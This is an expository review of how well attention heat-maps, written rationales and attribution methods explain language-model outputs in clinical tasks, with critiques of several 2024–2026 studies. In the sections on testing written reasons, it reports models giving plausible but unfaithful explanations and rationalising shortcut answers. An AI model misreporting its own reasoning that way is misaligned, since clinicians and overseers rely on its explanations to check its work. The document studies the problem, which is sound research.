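A large language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it processes the instructions, the note and everything it has written so far, and every head in every layer computes a new set of attention weights over that text. LLaMA-3-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it computes 1,024 sets of weights for each new token. A 100-token summary of a 2,000-token note involves about 210 million weights, and the model has no label-wise layer to supply one obvious set for display.

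In most of these models, a token can attend only to the text before it. If a note reads "pneumonia, later ruled out", the vector at "pneumonia" contains nothing about the words that follow, so the correction can affect the output only through later positions. The text the model generates also becomes part of its input. If the first sentence of a summary mentions diabetes, a later sentence about diet may come from that first sentence rather than from the note, and a heat-map of the note alone would not show this.

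A large language model can write its reasons before or after its answer. Reasons written afterwards can't have influenced the answer, though they may still describe the computation behind it correctly. If the model writes its reasons first, they become part of the input for the answer and can change it, but the model might also have given the same answer without them. Asking for reasons can therefore produce a different prediction from the one a hospital would otherwise use.

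### Heat-maps and rationales for anaesthesia risk

Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used both attention and written reasons in *Classifying American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status*. Before an operation, an anaesthesiologist assigns the patient a physical status class from I (healthy) to VI (brain-dead). The team fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to predict classes I to V from patient records, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The dataset covered 24,491 patients at a Taiwanese hospital.

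The heat-maps use attention weights from only the last of the model's 32 layers, averaged over all heads. Word pieces were merged into phrases, which were ranked by their attention from the output token. For one class III patient, the top 30 phrases included "cirrhosis", "nonhealing", "diabetes" and "72-year-old". In some cases, administrative or nonspecific words also ranked highly.

To get written rationales, they added a request for reasons to the prompt. They used this longer prompt only for explanations and measured accuracy with the shorter one, so the rationales don't come from the runs that produced the scored predictions. The fine-tuning data contained class labels but no reasons.

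Two anaesthesiologists rated the rationales for 40 patients. They found no invented facts in 69 of their 80 ratings, a minor invention in six and a major one in five, and in 73 they judged the rationale coherent with the principles of the classification. This is good evidence of plausibility, but the raters didn't see the predicted class, so they couldn't judge whether a rationale supported the model's prediction. The sample included class I patients, and the model misclassified every class I patient in the test set. Unless the sample contained very few class I patients, some of the rationales judged coherent were for patients the model had misclassified.

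Chen and colleagues did not test the heat-maps or the rationales for faithfulness. They call the attention analysis exploratory but also write that it confirms the model's focus on terms such as diabetes and stroke.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence of what the model uses. The model's input includes the anaesthesia plan, which the doctor may have chosen partly because of the patient's risk class. Leaving out the plan lowered micro-F1 from 0.780 to 0.734, so the plan partly revealed the risk class. It would be easy to count how often the heat-maps and rationales mention the plan, then remove it from individual records and check whether the predictions that change are the ones whose explanations mentioned the plan.

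### Tracing a summary to its source

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, use attention for a narrower task, which is to find the source sentence behind each sentence of a generated summary. Their software, ClinTrace, works as follows:

1. It splits the source document into sentences $S_1, S_2, \dots$
2. For each token $t$ that the model writes, it averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. This gives one weight, $\bar a_t(i)$, for each source token $i$.
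3. It adds up these weights within each source sentence and assigns the token to the sentence with the largest sum,
$$c_t = \max_j \sum_{i \in S_j} \bar a_t(i).$$
4. For each generated sentence, it cites every source sentence to which at least a set share of the tokens belong.
5. It combines the values of $c_t$, for instance by averaging them, into a "groundedness" score for the generated sentence. A low score should indicate that the source doesn't support it.

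Suppose a generated sentence has ten tokens. Seven are assigned to a source sentence about a cough, two to a sentence about a fever and one to a greeting. With a threshold of 20%, the software cites the sentences about the cough and the fever.

The team tested this by having models summarize online conversations between doctors and patients, and write the conclusions of chest X-ray reports from the findings. They used Qwen3-8B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which its developers fine-tuned on medical data. For comparison, they asked each model to cite its own sources.

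| Model and method | X-ray reports, F1 | X-ray reports, exact match | Conversations, F1 | Conversations, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, attention | 92.2 | 75.6 | 88.5 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3, own citations | 28.5 | 2.7 | 34.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3, random citations | 27.3 | 2.8 | 31.0 | 0.4 |
| HuatuoGPT, attention | 97.2 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 58.2 |
| HuatuoGPT, own citations | 32.6 | 0.5 | 41.9 | 0.9 |
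| HuatuoGPT, random citations | 28.0 | 2.3 | 30.3 | 0.6 |

Attention is far better than chance at finding a relevant sentence. Its lead over the models' own citations is less convincing, because the citations' low scores suggest a problem with the prompt or the citation format. A model that can summarise a report should be able to cite a relevant sentence more often than a random method does.

The correct answers in this test came from another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which marked the source sentences that support each generated sentence. Yan and colleagues checked 100 of its judgements by hand. The scores therefore measure whether a cited sentence supports the statement, which is what a clinician needs to know to verify it, but not whether the model used that sentence. The team could test this by deleting the cited sentence and seeing whether the statement disappears from the summary.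 They acknowledge that their method is "correlational, not causal".

Success at this task is also little evidence of success at explaining decisions. A sentence in a summary usually restates one or two sentences of the source, so the matching passage can be identified. A risk class has no such passage because it combines many facts about the patient without restating any of them.

The citations also depend on a small part of the attention. For HuatuoGPT's correctly traced statements, the average groundedness score was 0.021, which by the formula above means that the cited sentence received about 2% of a token's attention. The rest went to other source sentences, the instructions and the words already written. Adding up the weights also favours long sentences, because they have more tokens.

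### Flagging unsupported statements

In *From Attribution to Abstention*, "faithfulness" means that a generated statement is accurate to its source, not that an explanation reflects how the model works. Claude labelled about 38% of the statements from each model as unsupported or only partly supported.

The groundedness score predicted these statements fairly well for HuatuoGPT, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.767. A separate program that compares the meaning of each statement with the source sentences did equally well, at 0.764. For Qwen3, the groundedness score reached only 0.586 and the separate program 0.697. Even the 0.586 is inflated, because the team picked the best of six ways to combine the values of $c_t$ on the same data. Simple averaging gave 0.518, close to chance.

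Yan and colleagues suggest withholding the lowest-scoring statements until a clinician has reviewed them. For HuatuoGPT, withholding 20% raised the share of supported statements among the rest from 61.7% to 72.6%. Of 3,000 statements, the software would withhold 600, and about 490 of those would be unsupported, so reviewing them would be worthwhile. But about 660 of the original 1,150 unsupported statements would remain in the summaries without a warning, and clinicians might trust those more than before because the software would appear to have checked them.

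A correct citation doesn't guarantee a correct statement either. Only 63% of HuatuoGPT's correctly traced statements were fully supported. A model can draw on the right sentence and still misstate it, for example by turning "no effusion" into "small effusion". For Qwen3, the published shares of fully supported statements are 58% among correctly traced statements and 42% among the others. These can't both be right, because Qwen3's overall share is 62% and should fall between them.

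### Testing written reasons

People tend to find language models' explanations of their own answers convincing. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes why it is hard to tell whether they are also faithful. Nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with, and gradient methods are nearly impossible to use on very large models whose owners keep the parameters private. Researchers therefore mostly change the input and observe the output. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested several kinds of explanation this way, including lists of important words. They found that faithfulness depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task, so a good result for one model on one task isn't enough to conclude that explanations from other models or on other tasks are faithful.

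In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a test of this kind on 150 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam. Each of six models wrote its reasoning, named the clinical concepts behind its answer and then gave the answer. The researchers removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked the model again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as a real cause of the original answer.

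One question describes a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts. The researchers counted "congenital dysmorphic features" as unused because the answer stayed the same when they removed the jaw and palate findings from the question. Removing the vessel finding changed the answer. Three of the five concepts passed this test.

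Over all models and questions, 23.3% of the cited concepts passed. The share was lowest for symptoms (19.2%) and highest for anatomy (31.8%), with pathology, diagnostic findings and treatment in between. Bolla and colleagues advise clinicians to be especially careful with explanations that rely on symptoms. The difference between symptoms and anatomy is 12.6 points, with a margin of error of roughly nine points, given about 160 concepts in each category. Symptoms therefore probably do worse than anatomy, but how much worse is uncertain.

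The models may have used more than the 23.3% that this test detected. Suppose a question about a heart attack mentions chest pain, an abnormal ECG and a raised troponin, and any two of them are enough for the model to choose the right answer. Removing any one of them doesn't change the answer, so the test counts all three as unused, even if the model relied on all of them. Comprehensiveness scores have the same problem with repeated evidence, but this test is cruder because it ignores any fall in the model's confidence that doesn't change the answer.

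Some of the changes may also be unrelated to the concept removed. The same paper reports how often each model's answer changed when the researchers rephrased the question without altering the clinical facts, and how much answers varied when they asked the identical question ten times.

| Model | Accuracy | Changed after removing a cited concept | Changed after rephrasing | Differed between identical runs |
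|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 33% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% | 27% |

For three of the six models, rephrasing changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept that the model had cited. Their removal scores are therefore weak evidence that any of the cited concepts affected the answers. DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma changed their answers more than twice as often after removals as after rephrasing.

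This also affects the paper's most striking claim, that correct answers have less faithful explanations than wrong ones. Only 21.2% of the cited concepts passed when the answer was correct, compared with 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues think models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then rationalise them. But a model that is unsure of its answer will change it after almost any edit, and easy questions tend to contain more evidence than the model needs. Either effect would produce the same pattern without any shortcut.

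Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Differences in wording probably explain part of this gap. When a single model answered the same question more than once, its cited concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13% between runs, even though its reasoning texts stayed similar in meaning.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton and colleagues, 2025) uses a more careful design. A second language model writes realistic versions of each question with one concept changed, and a statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answer. Matton and colleagues then check whether the concepts with the largest effects are the ones the explanation mentions. This can reveal omissions, which Bolla and colleagues can't detect because they remove only concepts the model cited. For example, if changing the patient's sex changes the answer but the explanation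 never mentions sex, the explanation has left out a real cause. Matton and colleagues tested three language models on two sets of questions, one of them medical, and concluded that the models can give plausible but unfaithful explanations, which could make users overconfident.

Developers of newer medical systems still rely heavily on written reasons. In *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine systems in which language models plan and carry out several steps, such as searching guidelines and drafting a report. All nine produce written explanations, usually as a record of the steps, and most also link to the sources they retrieved. Few provide scores for individual inputs or explanations of the whole system. A record of the steps helps users check which guideline the system retrieved, but the reasons given at each step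 need the same tests as any other written reason. None of the studies reported a prospective trial in clinical use.

### Using a language model to explain another model

A hospital could keep a smaller classifier for predictions and ask a language model to explain them. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to score how important each token was to a BERT-type classifier. The texts were 200 research studies, not patient notes, and the classifier predicted whether each study was methodologically rigorous.

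GPT-4o could mask any tokens and receive the classifier's new prediction. It first masked each token separately, then masked 10 to 30 combinations of tokens in each of ten further rounds, and then scored the tokens in batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring tokens and averaged the change in the prediction, as in the AOPC tests of coding models.

| Method | AOPC (high is good) |
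|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, shown the tokens | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o, shown only their positions | 0.025 |

GPT-4o's scores were almost useless, and they cost about one dollar per study. It rated "pilot" as a sign of rigour, contrary to both SHAP and integrated gradients. GPT-4o had the information it needed, because it had already received the effect of masking each token, but it evidently failed to turn this long list of numbers into consistent scores. A newer model or a better prompt might do so, but there is little reason to use a language model for this step, since a few lines of ordinary code could sort the tokens by those effects.

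It makes more sense to let another method compute the scores and have the language model put them into words. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, tested this on a model that uses test results and other patient data, rather than notes, to predict whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Kamalov took 307 people with complete data and hid the results of some of the costly tests, such as brain scans for amyloid, to imitate patients who never had them.

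The first problem arose before any language model was involved. The prediction model needs a value for every test, so software fills in missing values, and the attribution method then assigns scores to these substitutes. If the scores are 0.10 for cognition, 0.06 for an MRI scan and 0.04 for an amyloid scan that the patient never had, the missing scan accounts for 20% of the total. Across five ways of filling in missing values, the share assigned to missing tests averaged between 12% and 23%. A language model that reports these scores accurately will repeat the error.

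The language models introduced further errors. With a simple prompt, the open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) mentioned only 48% of the missing tests. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%. Statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were correct in only 27% to 41% of cases. Kamalov could check these statements by putting the hidden results back. Software that checked the statements against the prediction model and sent errors back for correction raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. A similar check on a written explanation of a coding model could delete each word the explanation cites and reject the explanation if the code's probability barely changes.

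Developers can also train a text generator to match the classifier. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) argue in *WeNLEX* that most written explanations of X-ray classifiers can't be faithful, because their generators learn to copy human explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg raised the same objection to text generators in general. In WeNLEX, a second network turns each explanation into an image, which the classifier then processes. Training rewards explanations whose images lead the classifier to internal features and a diagnosis similar to those it produces for the original X-ray.

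This connects the explanation to the classifier, but WeNLEX generates the image from a numerical version of the explanation and produces the words a radiologist reads only after training. Information that helps to rebuild the image could therefore be present in the numbers but missing from the sentence. The classifier's features may also contain details it never uses for diagnosis, so an explanation could reproduce the features well without identifying the reason for the diagnosis. Researchers could test the words themselves by deleting or changing a finding in the X-ray that the sentence mentions.

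### Attention over text and images

Huang and colleagues suggest that combining text with images could overcome limitations of text-only attention, with heat-maps showing which parts of an X-ray and its report most influenced a decision. Their evidence is thin, and one of the works they cite as an example of combining X-rays and reports, the HLAN paper, describes a model that processes only text.

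Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested attention maps from vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They used three versions of MedGemma-4B (the original and two that they fine-tuned), LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL-8B, and they applied three checks:

1. Does more attention fall inside the box that a radiologist drew around the finding than inside a shifted or random box?
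2. How much of the map falls inside a radiologist's exact outline of the finding, compared with a shuffled map?
3. If they hide one small patch of the X-ray at a time, does the answer depend most on the patches with the most attention?

The attention maps failed the first check. For the original MedGemma, the true box had a lower coverage score (0.037) than the shifted box (0.042) and the two kinds of random box (0.048 and 0.052).

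The results of the second check are less bad than the paper suggests. No vision-language model had more than 22% of its map inside the outline, but DenseNet121, an ordinary X-ray classifier that the researchers used as a control, had only 20.9%, slightly less than the 21.4% of one fine-tuned MedGemma. Both control classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, clearly did better than shuffled maps and passed. The best MedGemma maps also did better than shuffled ones for most findings, while Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-RAD did very badly.

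The third check, a deletion test for images, is the most relevant to faithfulness. For MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, attention to a patch correlated slightly negatively with the effect of hiding it, between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second dataset, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, around 0.06. Attention was therefore almost useless for identifying which regions affected the answer. Hiding one of 256 patches may be too small a change to test some findings, since most of an enlarged heart stays visible. Integrated gradients also failed, and the published patch results don't include the two control classifiers, so it is unclear how well any map could do on this check.

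LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation of 0.137, but this was because the X-ray had almost no effect on its answers. It gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time. An attention map over the X-ray would still have a brightest region, and a radiologist could easily mistake that region for the basis of the answer. Before displaying such a map, developers should check whether removing the whole image changes the answer.

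A model can use the right region of an image even if its attention map doesn't highlight it. Sadanandan and Behzadan could not access the image attention of CheXagent, a vision-language model built for chest X-rays, so they hid the region a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with that of hiding a random area of the same size. Hiding the boxed region had a much larger effect on one dataset, but on the other the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

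ClinTrace reports a more favourable result on a simpler question, whether a generated sentence should cite a photograph. In 257 conversations that included a photograph, attention indicated this fairly well, with an F1 of 82 for Qwen3 and 81 for HuatuoGPT, compared with 43 and 48 for random guesses. So attention may help to show which source a statement came from, even if it can't show which part of an image mattered. Neither study tested the combined map that Huang and colleagues hope for, which would rank words and image regions together by their influence on a decision.

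### Small models trained in a hospital

Huang and colleagues also argue for smaller models that specialise in clinical text. They cite work in which such models did better than larger ones on MIMIC notes. A hospital can train a small model on its own computers without sending patients' records elsewhere, and researchers can design it from the start for causal analysis.

The anaesthesia study is a recent comparison. Two older types of classifier, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a support vector machine, used only weighted word counts.

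| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.815 | 0.348 |
| Support vector machine | 0.809 | 0.322 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.780 | 0.316 |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 0.762 | 0.372 |
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.757 | 0.349 |

The largest model scored lower than simple word counts on both measures. Chen and colleagues point out that much of the relevant information was in standard terms, partly because their software had converted laboratory results into words such as "anemia". Word counts handle such terms well. BioBERT had the best macro-F1, although it received only the first 512 tokens of each record. On the 694 records short enough for every model, LLaMA had a micro-F1 of 0.879, but always answering "class II" would have scored 0.869. BioBERT again had the higher macro-F1, at 0.469 against 0.333.

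Other tasks favour larger models. On rare codes, the Claude Opus 4.6 system that Yock and colleagues tested did much better than PLM-ICD. Of two medical models, MedGemma (27 billion parameters) answered 87% of the medical exam questions correctly, while OpenBioLLM (8 billion) answered 55%. Kamalov found that larger open-weight models described attribution scores more accurately. A small model therefore makes most sense for a narrow task with plenty of labelled records.

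Yan and colleagues argue that medical fine-tuning also makes attention more useful, because HuatuoGPT's attention was better than Qwen3's at flagging unsupported statements. The two models are almost the same size, so the comparison provides no evidence about small models. They also come from different generations of the Qwen family, so fine-tuning may not explain the difference.

A hospital can use a large model and still keep its records private. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA-3 on a secure computing platform in Taiwan without sending records to outside commercial servers, which is possible because anyone can download the model's parameters. Having the parameters also helps with explanations, because the hospital can compute gradients, change attention weights and copy activations between runs. With a commercial model available only over the internet, it can do little more than edit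 the input and observe the output, and the provider may replace the model after the hospital has tested it.

Small models do take less computation to test, which matters because a deletion test may need hundreds of runs for each note. Word-count models also have an advantage over attention because each input is the count of one word, so its score applies to the word itself. But XGBoost combines too many trees for anyone to understand by reading them, so a hospital would still need a method such as SHAP to explain the model's predictions, and would have to test those scores by deletion too.
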